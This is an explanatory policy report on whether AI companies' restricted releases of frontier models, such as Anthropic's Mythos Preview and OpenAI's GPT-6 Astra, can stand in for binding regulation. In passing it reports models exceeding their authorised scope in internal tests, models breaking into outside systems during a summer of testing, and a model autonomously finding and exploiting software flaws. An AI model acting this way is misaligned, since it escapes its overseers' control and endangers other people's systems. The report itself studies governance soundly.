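# Can AI companies' restricted-release decisions substitute for binding regulation of frontier models?

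## What restricted release and binding regulation are

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners and more than forty other organisations under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). No regulator had required this, and none could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone, which is why Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls the public "relieved" rather than "protected".

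Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The frontier moves, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a China-based international body, therefore defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold. Legislators want something easier to measure and have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations; a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give both figures and warn that compute is a coarse proxy, since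 better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, as the law firm CMS notes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

### Release choices, and which of them a developer can undo

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI models, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. From least to most open, they are fully closed, staged release, a hosted website, a programming interface, downloadable models, and fully open models, whose training data and code are also public. Four levels are enough for the question in this report.

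Under the most closed form of release, only the company's employees can use the model, and in the extreme case nobody else knows it exists. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review that the company held before giving staff access, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

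The next option is release to selected partners, where the developer picks who gets access and on what terms. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Solaiman treats this restriction as a separate decision from the technical means of access. A company can restrict access to a model that it runs on its own servers, or to one that users download. The restriction is much weaker for a download, because people who have the file can pass it on.

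General release with safeguards opens the model to any paying or registered user, while refusal training and automatic filters block dangerous requests. It is no longer clearly separate from partner access. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations, which it explained in their shared system card. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those blocks and went to a small number of trusted partners. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict high-risk cyber uses in their public models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. "Restricted release" therefore has to cover capabilities withheld from a widely available model as well as whole models withheld from all but a few users.

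The last position is open weights. The weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private, while others publish everything. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that this difference matters because the exact mix of published components determines the benefits and risks. In either case, the developer cannot take the model back once others have downloaded the weights.

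A developer can reverse the first three choices but not the fourth. As long as the model runs on computers the developer controls, every request passes through them. According to Toh and Jain, this lets the developer monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy, and publishing an improved version later does not change it.

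A developer can reverse even a worldwide general release. Three days after Fable 5 went public, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everybody, then restored it worldwide on 1 July (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Withdrawal ends future use but cannot recall an attack program that somebody wrote with the model the day before. It also works only if the weights have stayed secret. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after its developer began with hosted access, turning a staged release into an open one ahead of schedule.

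A company that chooses to restrict access to a model can also loosen those restrictions on its own, for good reasons or bad ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from letting only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-level model to offering a public version, with safeguards, in less than three months.

### Forms of binding regulation

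Binding regulation means rules that apply whether or not a company agrees, backed by penalties, orders or liability. Much of what is called AI governance falls outside this definition. A safety framework, for example, is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions, and the developer can rewrite it. Contracts fall in between, because a court can enforce them, but only against a company that chose to sign. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight of AI companies in three steps, with a contract as the second. A company first publishes who inside it has the power to stop a model, then signs a contract that gives an outsider such a power, and finally a law makes the arrangement binding.

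The lightest form of regulation is a duty to disclose. The developer must publish or file an account of what its model can do and how the developer handles the risks, and may then release the model as it likes. California's and New York's frontier AI statutes are largely of this type. Just Security points out that neither gives a regulator the power to halt a release.

Incident reporting adds later information by requiring a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong or nearly has. Such a requirement is hard to design. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the possibility of reporting fatigue and looks to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has immunity provisions for people who report. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries whose preparedness the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents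 and near misses.

Both duties rely mainly on the developer's own account of its conduct. A mandatory audit brings in an outside body to check whether the controls exist and work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks what safety and security standards a statute should have companies audited against, apart from their own policies and existing regulations. Without such standards, an auditor can establish that a company kept its commitments but has no basis for judging whether they were the right ones.

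Under a licensing law, a developer must wait for an authority's approval, whereas the duties above let it proceed unless something stops it. A licence can be required at different stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require one before training, so that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems. Just Security also discusses licences for large training runs, but it most firmly recommends that a regulator test a finished model when the developer wants to make it broadly available, with the power to keep it off the market. This second design does not restrict internal use, which matters if some of the danger exists before release.

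Under rules that rely on orders to halt, activity is allowed by default, but an authority can step in to stop it. Perez examined forty instruments of AI governance, from statutes to company frameworks, and found binding requirements to stop something in seven. Six of these apply to an AI system or service built on a model, or to some use of it. Only the EU's AI Act applies such a power to the general-purpose model itself. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that fails to comply. Perez also distinguishes withdrawing a model from the market from switching it off. A company could comply with an order to withdraw a model while its own staff carried on using it.

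Liability works through the courts after harm has happened. It affects release decisions indirectly, by giving companies that expect to pay for a disaster a reason to avoid one. California's bill SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue when a model caused or materially enabled catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Legislators can also reduce liability in exchange for compliance with other forms of regulation, for example by shielding companies that submit to audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises concerns about giving companies broad protection in exchange for shallow audits.

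### What it would take to be a substitute

Suppose a drug maker finds that its new painkiller is very effective but damages the heart in a small number of patients, so it decides to supply only hospitals that can monitor people while they take it. If the country has no medicines regulator, this decision is voluntary, but it still protects patients. Someone who avoids a heart attack because of it benefits just as much as if the law had required it.

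Now put the same company in a country with a regulator. It may well make the same decision, for the same reasons. But a rival with a similar pill now faces the same rules, and if the company changes its mind next year it has to persuade somebody other than its own board. The comparison with medicines is one that people in this debate make themselves. CMS calls California's duties on AI developers light in comparison with those in the pharmaceutical sector, and *Silent Updates* (2026) cites pharmaceuticals, along with aviation and medical devices, as industries that already live with formal rules on disclosing and re-evaluating changes to a product. It is not a perfect comparison, and *Silent Updates* does not claim that the risks are identical. (Open weights would correspond to publishing the recipe for the pill in a world where everyone has a laboratory.)

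What the regulator adds in the second country can be split into five functions, and a substitute for regulation is something that performs them.

1. It covers every developer. Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview bound Anthropic. A rule about heart-damaging painkillers binds the careful manufacturer and also the one that would have sold them in supermarkets.
2. It lasts when it becomes costly. A company can lift its own restriction in the very quarter when a competitor starts taking its customers. Laws end as well, and the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI. The difference is that the company bearing the cost cannot end them by itself.
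3. Outsiders can check compliance. Toh and Jain see this as the weak point when developers decide for themselves how restricted a model should be: the method is fast, but nobody independent verifies the result.
4. Breaches have consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate answerability, where somebody has to explain a decision, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. A published record gives only the first.
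5. The decision rests with someone accountable to the public. Somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and here it is a person whom voters, legislators or courts can remove or overrule.

These are things regulation is meant to do, but an actual statute may do several of them badly, so it would be unfair to compare company practice with an ideal law that no legislature has passed. A state law is hard to apply to a developer on another continent. CMS notes that California's act caps fines at $1 million per violation, and considers this hardly a disincentive for companies of this size. Toh and Jain, who want public bodies to set the rules on access, still describe statutory thresholds as slow and coarse.

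Keeping the dangerous capability away from bad actors is deliberately not among the five, because whether limited access does that depends on the limit, whoever imposes it. If a licensing authority had ordered the same partner-only release that Anthropic chose, a stolen password would have done the same damage.

Restricted release could substitute for binding regulation fully or partially. Full substitution would mean that company decisions perform all five functions about as well as a realistic law would. Partial substitution is a much weaker claim. Restricted release might perform one function but not the others, for example if a company gave inspectors full access to its safeguards but no power to compel it to act. Or it might fill in temporarily, such as during the months between a capability's appearance and the date a statute covering it takes effect. In this temporary sense, a company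 that holds back a dangerous model for half a year has done something useful, even if its decision is little evidence of what its rivals will do or what will happen the following year.

The remaining possibility is that restricted release and binding regulation each work better when the other is present. A drug regulator relies on manufacturers to notice problems first and to hold back doubtful products without waiting for an order, and a manufacturer finds it easier to hold back when its rivals must meet the same standard. The EU's arrangements for AI already work partly this way. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, the developer determines whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and undertakes to withhold the model if they are not. The Commission also has the power to order a withdrawal. In such a system, restricted release is one of the ways a company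 complies with the law, so it makes little sense to ask whether it could replace the law.

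## Which models companies have held back, and how they decided

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company warned that the model could be used for mass-produced fake news, spam and impersonation, and at first it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had meanwhile trained and published their own copy of the full-size model, so holding back the original for longer would have achieved little. OpenAI made these decisions before AI companies had safety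 frameworks. It also published each version as downloadable weights, so it could not have withdrawn any of them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first heard of Mythos Preview through an accidental leak. In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open, including a draft blog post about the model. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the leak forced Anthropic to confirm that the model existed and to bring its announcement forward to 7 April.

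Anthropic named cyberattack as the danger that day. Over a few weeks, it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported that the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. Because attackers could use such flaws to break into systems, the company wanted defenders to have the model first so they could find and repair them.

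There is good evidence that the model is much better at hacking than earlier models, but less evidence about how it would do against a well-defended target. Outside testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, and it was the first frontier model to finish. Anthropic's reported conclusion from this test covered only small company networks with weak security. Anthropic also gave the model crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox and asked it for working attacks. It did far better than its predecessors, but the test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had since fixed.

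The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The forty-odd other organisations all built or maintained critical software. Anthropic committed $100 million in credit for using the model and a separate $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations. Once the credit ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

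Partners got a less guarded model than Anthropic would have sold to the public. Automatic classifiers monitored their use for everything from writing computer worms, which Anthropic prohibits, to ordinary searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not block flagged requests, because doing so would have hindered the defensive work, but it kept its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against cyberattacks therefore depended almost entirely on choosing partners well and monitoring them. This does not protect against people who get access without being chosen, as a few reportedly did on the first day.

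Anthropic also said it would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it gave everyone a model of this class. It planned to test these first on an upcoming model in its less capable Opus line, where a failure would do less harm.

### Whether Anthropic's own policy required the restriction

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". One would have expected the decision to come from that policy, which is the company's safety framework.

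Some secondary accounts have linked Mythos Preview to the AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions of the policy assigned models to these numbered levels, each with its own required precautions. One unconfirmed claim is that Mythos Preview triggered ASL-4, while Digital Watch placed it at or near the ASL-3 threshold for cyber capabilities. Neither account fits the policy in force at the time. Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, no longer uses safety levels as thresholds and keeps the term only for bundles of precautions. Anthropic does mention ASL-3 in the model's system card, but as a benchmark for its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

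Under the new version, the company assessed Mythos Preview for four kinds of catastrophic risk: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour, and automated research that moves dangerously fast. Anthropic covered cyberattacks, which were not among the four, in a separate chapter. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low overall, and it expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it made the model generally available. As far as the card shows, Anthropic held back a model that it could have released under its own framework.

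Anthropic did more than its rules required by limiting access, which is to its credit. But because the rules didn't require the restriction, they also didn't set conditions for ending it. Under the company's framework, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the risk assessment. Anthropic writes only that "we decided" to limit access, without naming an officer or committee.

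The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its last risk report. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own deadline for this. The argument depends partly on when the model counted as deployed, and Anthropic's 7 April announcement says many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

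Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed senior US officials, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Digital Watch concludes that no independent technical authority had prior access. That seems to conflict with the system card, which lists government organisations among Anthropic's outside testers, unless Digital Watch means a body with legal powers over the release.

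### How Anthropic loosened the limit

Published figures for the size of Project Glasswing range from about 40 organisations to more than 200, mostly because they refer to different dates or count different things. The eleven launch partners and more than 40 others make just over 50, which Anthropic later rounded to 50. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Reports of "150 organisations" therefore cover only the newcomers, while Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) gives the total. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) gave a figure of more than 200 companies and governments, which is compatible with Anthropic's rounded numbers. Accounts that date the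 expansion to May seem to refer to the same expansion.

The newcomers came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Demand was much greater than the access granted. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Anthropic always saw the restriction as a temporary head start for defenders.

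In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, went to the vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

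The two statements may both be true, although they seem to conflict. On 2 June Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, since a defender and an attacker may type the same request. With Fable 5, Anthropic gave up a good deal of precision. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that its filters might also divert some legitimate security work away from the model. It is harder to tell from outside whether the filters had also become strong enough within the week, or whether Anthropic had settled for less than it wanted on 2 June.

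The public waited nine weeks after the April announcement for a model of this class. Access to its unfiltered cyber abilities was still limited in early December, after the US government had ordered an interruption in the summer and Anthropic had widened access several times.

The first of these, on 21 August, let customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have Mythos 5 scan their own code without prompting the model directly. They received a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly and steer it towards something harmful. Someone who receives only a patch has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic was also arranging for makers of security software to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

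On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single group of partners with three tiers of direct access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. Every tier includes the Mythos models, with filters adjusted to the kind of work.

- Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. An individual with a paid subscription can apply, with a government photo ID and a description of their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
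- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences. Each can have up to 75 users, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
- Specialized Access, for up to 25 users per organisation, covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. The existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

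Organisations attest to their own security controls, such as multi-factor authentication, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April the company suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing in the medium term. Eight months later Anthropic was still running admissions itself, with the government involved only at the top level.

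Since June, Anthropic has continued to pair each restricted Mythos model with a public Fable model. It released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Mythos 5.2 went straight into the existing tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the public version as the company's most capable model for technical work. By November, the general release no longer came later than the restricted one.

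### OpenAI's and Google's limits

OpenAI vets security professionals through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Axios described in June as a two-tier system similar to Anthropic's.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under a written policy, its *Preparedness Framework*, which ranks models by how dangerous they are in several fields, including cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first that OpenAI had given any model in cybersecurity.

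Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations, and in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the company promised access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through another programme, Daybreak. The most severe cyber rating in OpenAI's framework therefore led to limits on cyber capabilities and a delay of a few days for everything else, while the public waited much longer for a Mythos-class model.

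OpenAI treated the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, differently. On 28 September, Reuters cited a WSJ report that the company had dropped the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a different danger. Vetting users helps when the worry is a malicious customer, but a model can overstep its instructions even when the customer is honest. This may be why OpenAI shelved the release altogether instead of finding a smaller group of users for it.

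Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). It is less clear than with the other two companies what danger, if any, Google had in mind and which rule it applied. A company may also limit access at first because it lacks computing capacity or wants to find faults before most customers do, so the restricted launch is weak evidence that Google held anything back for safety.

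### The cases compared

| Model | Danger named | Basis for the decision | Who had access first | How long the limit lasted, and what eased it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Fake news, spam, impersonation | OpenAI's judgement; no safety framework existed | Everyone, but only to smaller versions | Nine months; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cyberattack | Anthropic's judgement, outside its safety framework | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No general release; a filtered public model of the same class came after nine weeks |
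| Mythos 5 to 5.2 (from June 2026) | Mainly cyberattack | Anthropic's access rules | Existing Glasswing partners | Still in force in early December; Anthropic widened access in August and October |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber capabilities (September 2026) | Cyberattack | Critical rating under OpenAI's framework | A small group of testers | Open-ended at launch; OpenAI planned to relax it through Daybreak |
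| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Model exceeding its authorised scope | Internal tests at OpenAI | No public release | Shelved before its planned October release |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Selected users | Began on 30 September |

The public's wait has shortened from nine months for GPT-2 to nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, a few days for Astra, and no wait for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception. Waits have shortened partly because a company that runs a model on its own servers can sell most of it immediately and restrict only the dangerous part. In 2019 OpenAI was publishing weights, so it could only hold back the whole model. Running models on company servers makes restraint much cheaper, but protection, which used to depend on choosing fifty partners, now depends on filters working against millions of users.

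An outsider who had read both companies' safety frameworks would have had trouble predicting their release decisions. Anthropic imposed the tighter restriction, though no rule required it, while OpenAI gave Astra its most severe cyber rating and started selling it the same week. The frameworks may still have shaped the companies' precautions out of public view, and OpenAI's August pause suggests that its framework did.

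The list also includes only restrictions that became public, sometimes without the company announcing them. Mythos Preview came to light through a badly configured database before Anthropic was ready to announce it, and a newspaper broke the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If companies quietly abandoned other models because they were dangerous, those models would be missing, so there may have been more caution than the table suggests. The list also leaves out models that companies should have held back but released.

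## The case that company restraint is enough

No law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. People who oppose new AI rules see decisions like this as evidence that the rules are unnecessary. They mostly argue that company restraint is enough when combined with the consumer protection and liability laws that already apply to every business.

President Trump is the most powerful supporter of this view. His administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what he calls "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He sees the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies as a backstop that "will rein things in if we have to", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Andrew Ferguson,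 who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, would consider new powers only after existing law had proved insufficient.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives more qualified support. It praises the voluntary accord that the leading companies signed with Trump in September, but doubts that the accord can govern AI for long. It also worries that nobody has defined what the government may do to a company that breaks it.

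### Knowledge, speed and flexibility

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, especially before release. Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do to browsers and operating systems by testing it for weeks. Few public bodies could have done the same. Karpf points out in *The Mythos Deferral* that the Bank of England cannot assemble a team to test such a model by attacking it, and that Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers for access.

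Karpf draws the opposite conclusion from this. When regulators publicly welcomed Anthropic's restraint, they were relying on the company's assessment of its own product. Knowing what a model can do also doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. A legislature could narrow the gap in knowledge by requiring developers to share their results. Supporters of self-governance reply that an outside auditor can provide the missing check. Cato describes the auditor as a specialised, highly technical body that examines the company's claims, though much depends on who chooses and pays it.

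One argument for relying on company restraint is that companies can act faster than legislators. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed. The Act entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024, and its duties phase in through 2027. Anthropic announced its restriction on Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff first used the model.

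This comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the time needed to write a law against the time needed to make one decision. Officials who already have a power can use it quickly. The US issued its export-control directive on Fable 5 three days after the model went public. The European Central Bank, which already supervised the largest eurozone banks, gave them until 31 October to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reported. But an existing power may fit a new problem badly. The Fable 5 directive was aimed at foreign nationals, yet it led to every user losing access. The speed argument is therefore strongest for dangers that no legislature has yet addressed. Even there, it supports relying on companies only until a law arrives, while its proponents want to show that company restraint is enough without one.

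Supporters also say that fixed rules go out of date. An article in the National Law Review warns that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. Anthropic, for example, has repeatedly changed its own access rules. If lawmakers had passed a statute in May allowing access only to chosen partners, it would have blocked the code-scanning service that Anthropic opened to business customers in August, even though opening it looks like an improvement.

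That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but a binding rule can be broad. The same article suggests that a legal duty to have effective controls and independent testing would stay useful much longer than rules specifying how to build a model. With a broad duty, though, someone must decide what counts as "effective". Cato raises this problem about the accord, asking who would determine whether a company's controls are "robust". Voluntary wording is just as vague, and no court or agency is responsible for interpreting it.

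Other industries offer some support for starting with voluntary rules. Karpf cites the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which he says began with voluntary industry commitments, and the Basel Accords on bank capital, which are non-binding agreements between supervisors. He thinks Mythos is different because those arrangements each had something to measure, such as the concentration of a chemical or a bank's capital ratio, while there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough for Europe's banks. Binding rules followed in both cases, so these precedents better support starting with voluntary rules than relying on them permanently.

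### Restraint that nobody forced

The Mythos decision shows that a company can delay selling a valuable product even when no law requires it to. It is little evidence of how rivals would behave, though, and Karpf expects the arrangement to fail when a capable developer appears that does not care about regulators' gratitude.

The leaders of the companies that showed restraint also don't think restraint is enough. On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules, both citing their companies' recent voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

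Ferguson distrusts such requests, warning that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. According to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*, he is particularly wary of companies that support regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. He may be right about their motives, since a large company can usually absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one. But a rule requested out of self-interest can still be useful, and voluntary standards can favour incumbents too. Cato observes that smaller companies took no part when the largest ones agreed the accord that may eventually govern them all.

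### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI signed for the companies.

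The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company promises:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
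2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Zuckerberg called this a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. The Cato Institute likes that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that an audit may find a flaw before it harms anyone.

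The accord contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish audit results. Trump described it as "morally" binding. House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), called it a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations".

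None of the four layers specifies when a company should withhold a model. A signatory could implement all four and still release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone if its own team, auditor and board committee were satisfied with the controls. The accord might make signatories more careful about releases, but it does not commit them to the kind of restraint Anthropic showed in April. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, so the signatories did not present it as a permanent alternative to legislation.

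On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the signatories are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the independent board committees meet to review compliance.

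Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for their internal minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in early January may have little to measure a company against except its own plans. Still, an outsider can much more easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain day than whether its controls are robust.

### Whether the FTC can enforce a promise

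Supporters answer that existing law can make up for the lack of penalties. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promises a safety measure and fails to provide it may have broken the law. Cato thinks this could give the government enough "teeth" to punish bad actors. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, also expects that the FTC can enforce the accord.

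The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a 2023 article by the law firm Kelley Drye about an earlier set of White House AI pledges, gives several examples. The agency brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the US. It also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own rules.

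To win a deception case, the FTC must show three things: there was a representation, omission or practice; it was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it was material, meaning it would probably affect what consumers do or decide (FTC 2016, restating its 1983 policy). The 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among the practices found deceptive.

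If a company told its customers that an independent auditor checks its models, when it had never hired one, that would be a fairly straightforward case of deception. A bank choosing between AI suppliers might well have relied on the claim.

Now suppose the company did hire an auditor, but its model breaks into a hospital's network anyway. The FTC would have to show that the company's controls were not "robust". The company could reply that robust controls sometimes fail, and the accord gives no definition that would settle the dispute. The FTC may also struggle to show that the promise misled any consumer, since the hospital may never have used the product or heard of the accord.

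Kelley Drye acknowledges that the 2023 pledges left "wiggle room" through words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", but replies that the FTC judges a statement by the net impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, not by how a contracts lawyer would read it. The agency has brought hundreds of cases over vague privacy policies on this basis. Most of its privacy cases settled, though, so judges have tested the approach in fewer cases than the agency has brought.

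The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no promise. Ferguson reads this power narrowly. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and the agency cancelled the settlement order after he became chair. In August 2026 he said that the FTC's AI enforcement focused on companies that oversell their products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

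Even a vigorous FTC would have trouble using deception law to keep a restriction in place. In April Anthropic said only that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. If it had openly changed its mind in May, it probably would not have deceived anyone. The FTC can punish a company for secretly abandoning a promise, but it has little power over one that does so openly. The law also gives companies a reason to promise vaguely, or not at all. Kelley Drye, which argues for enforcement, says the pledges do not replace legislation.

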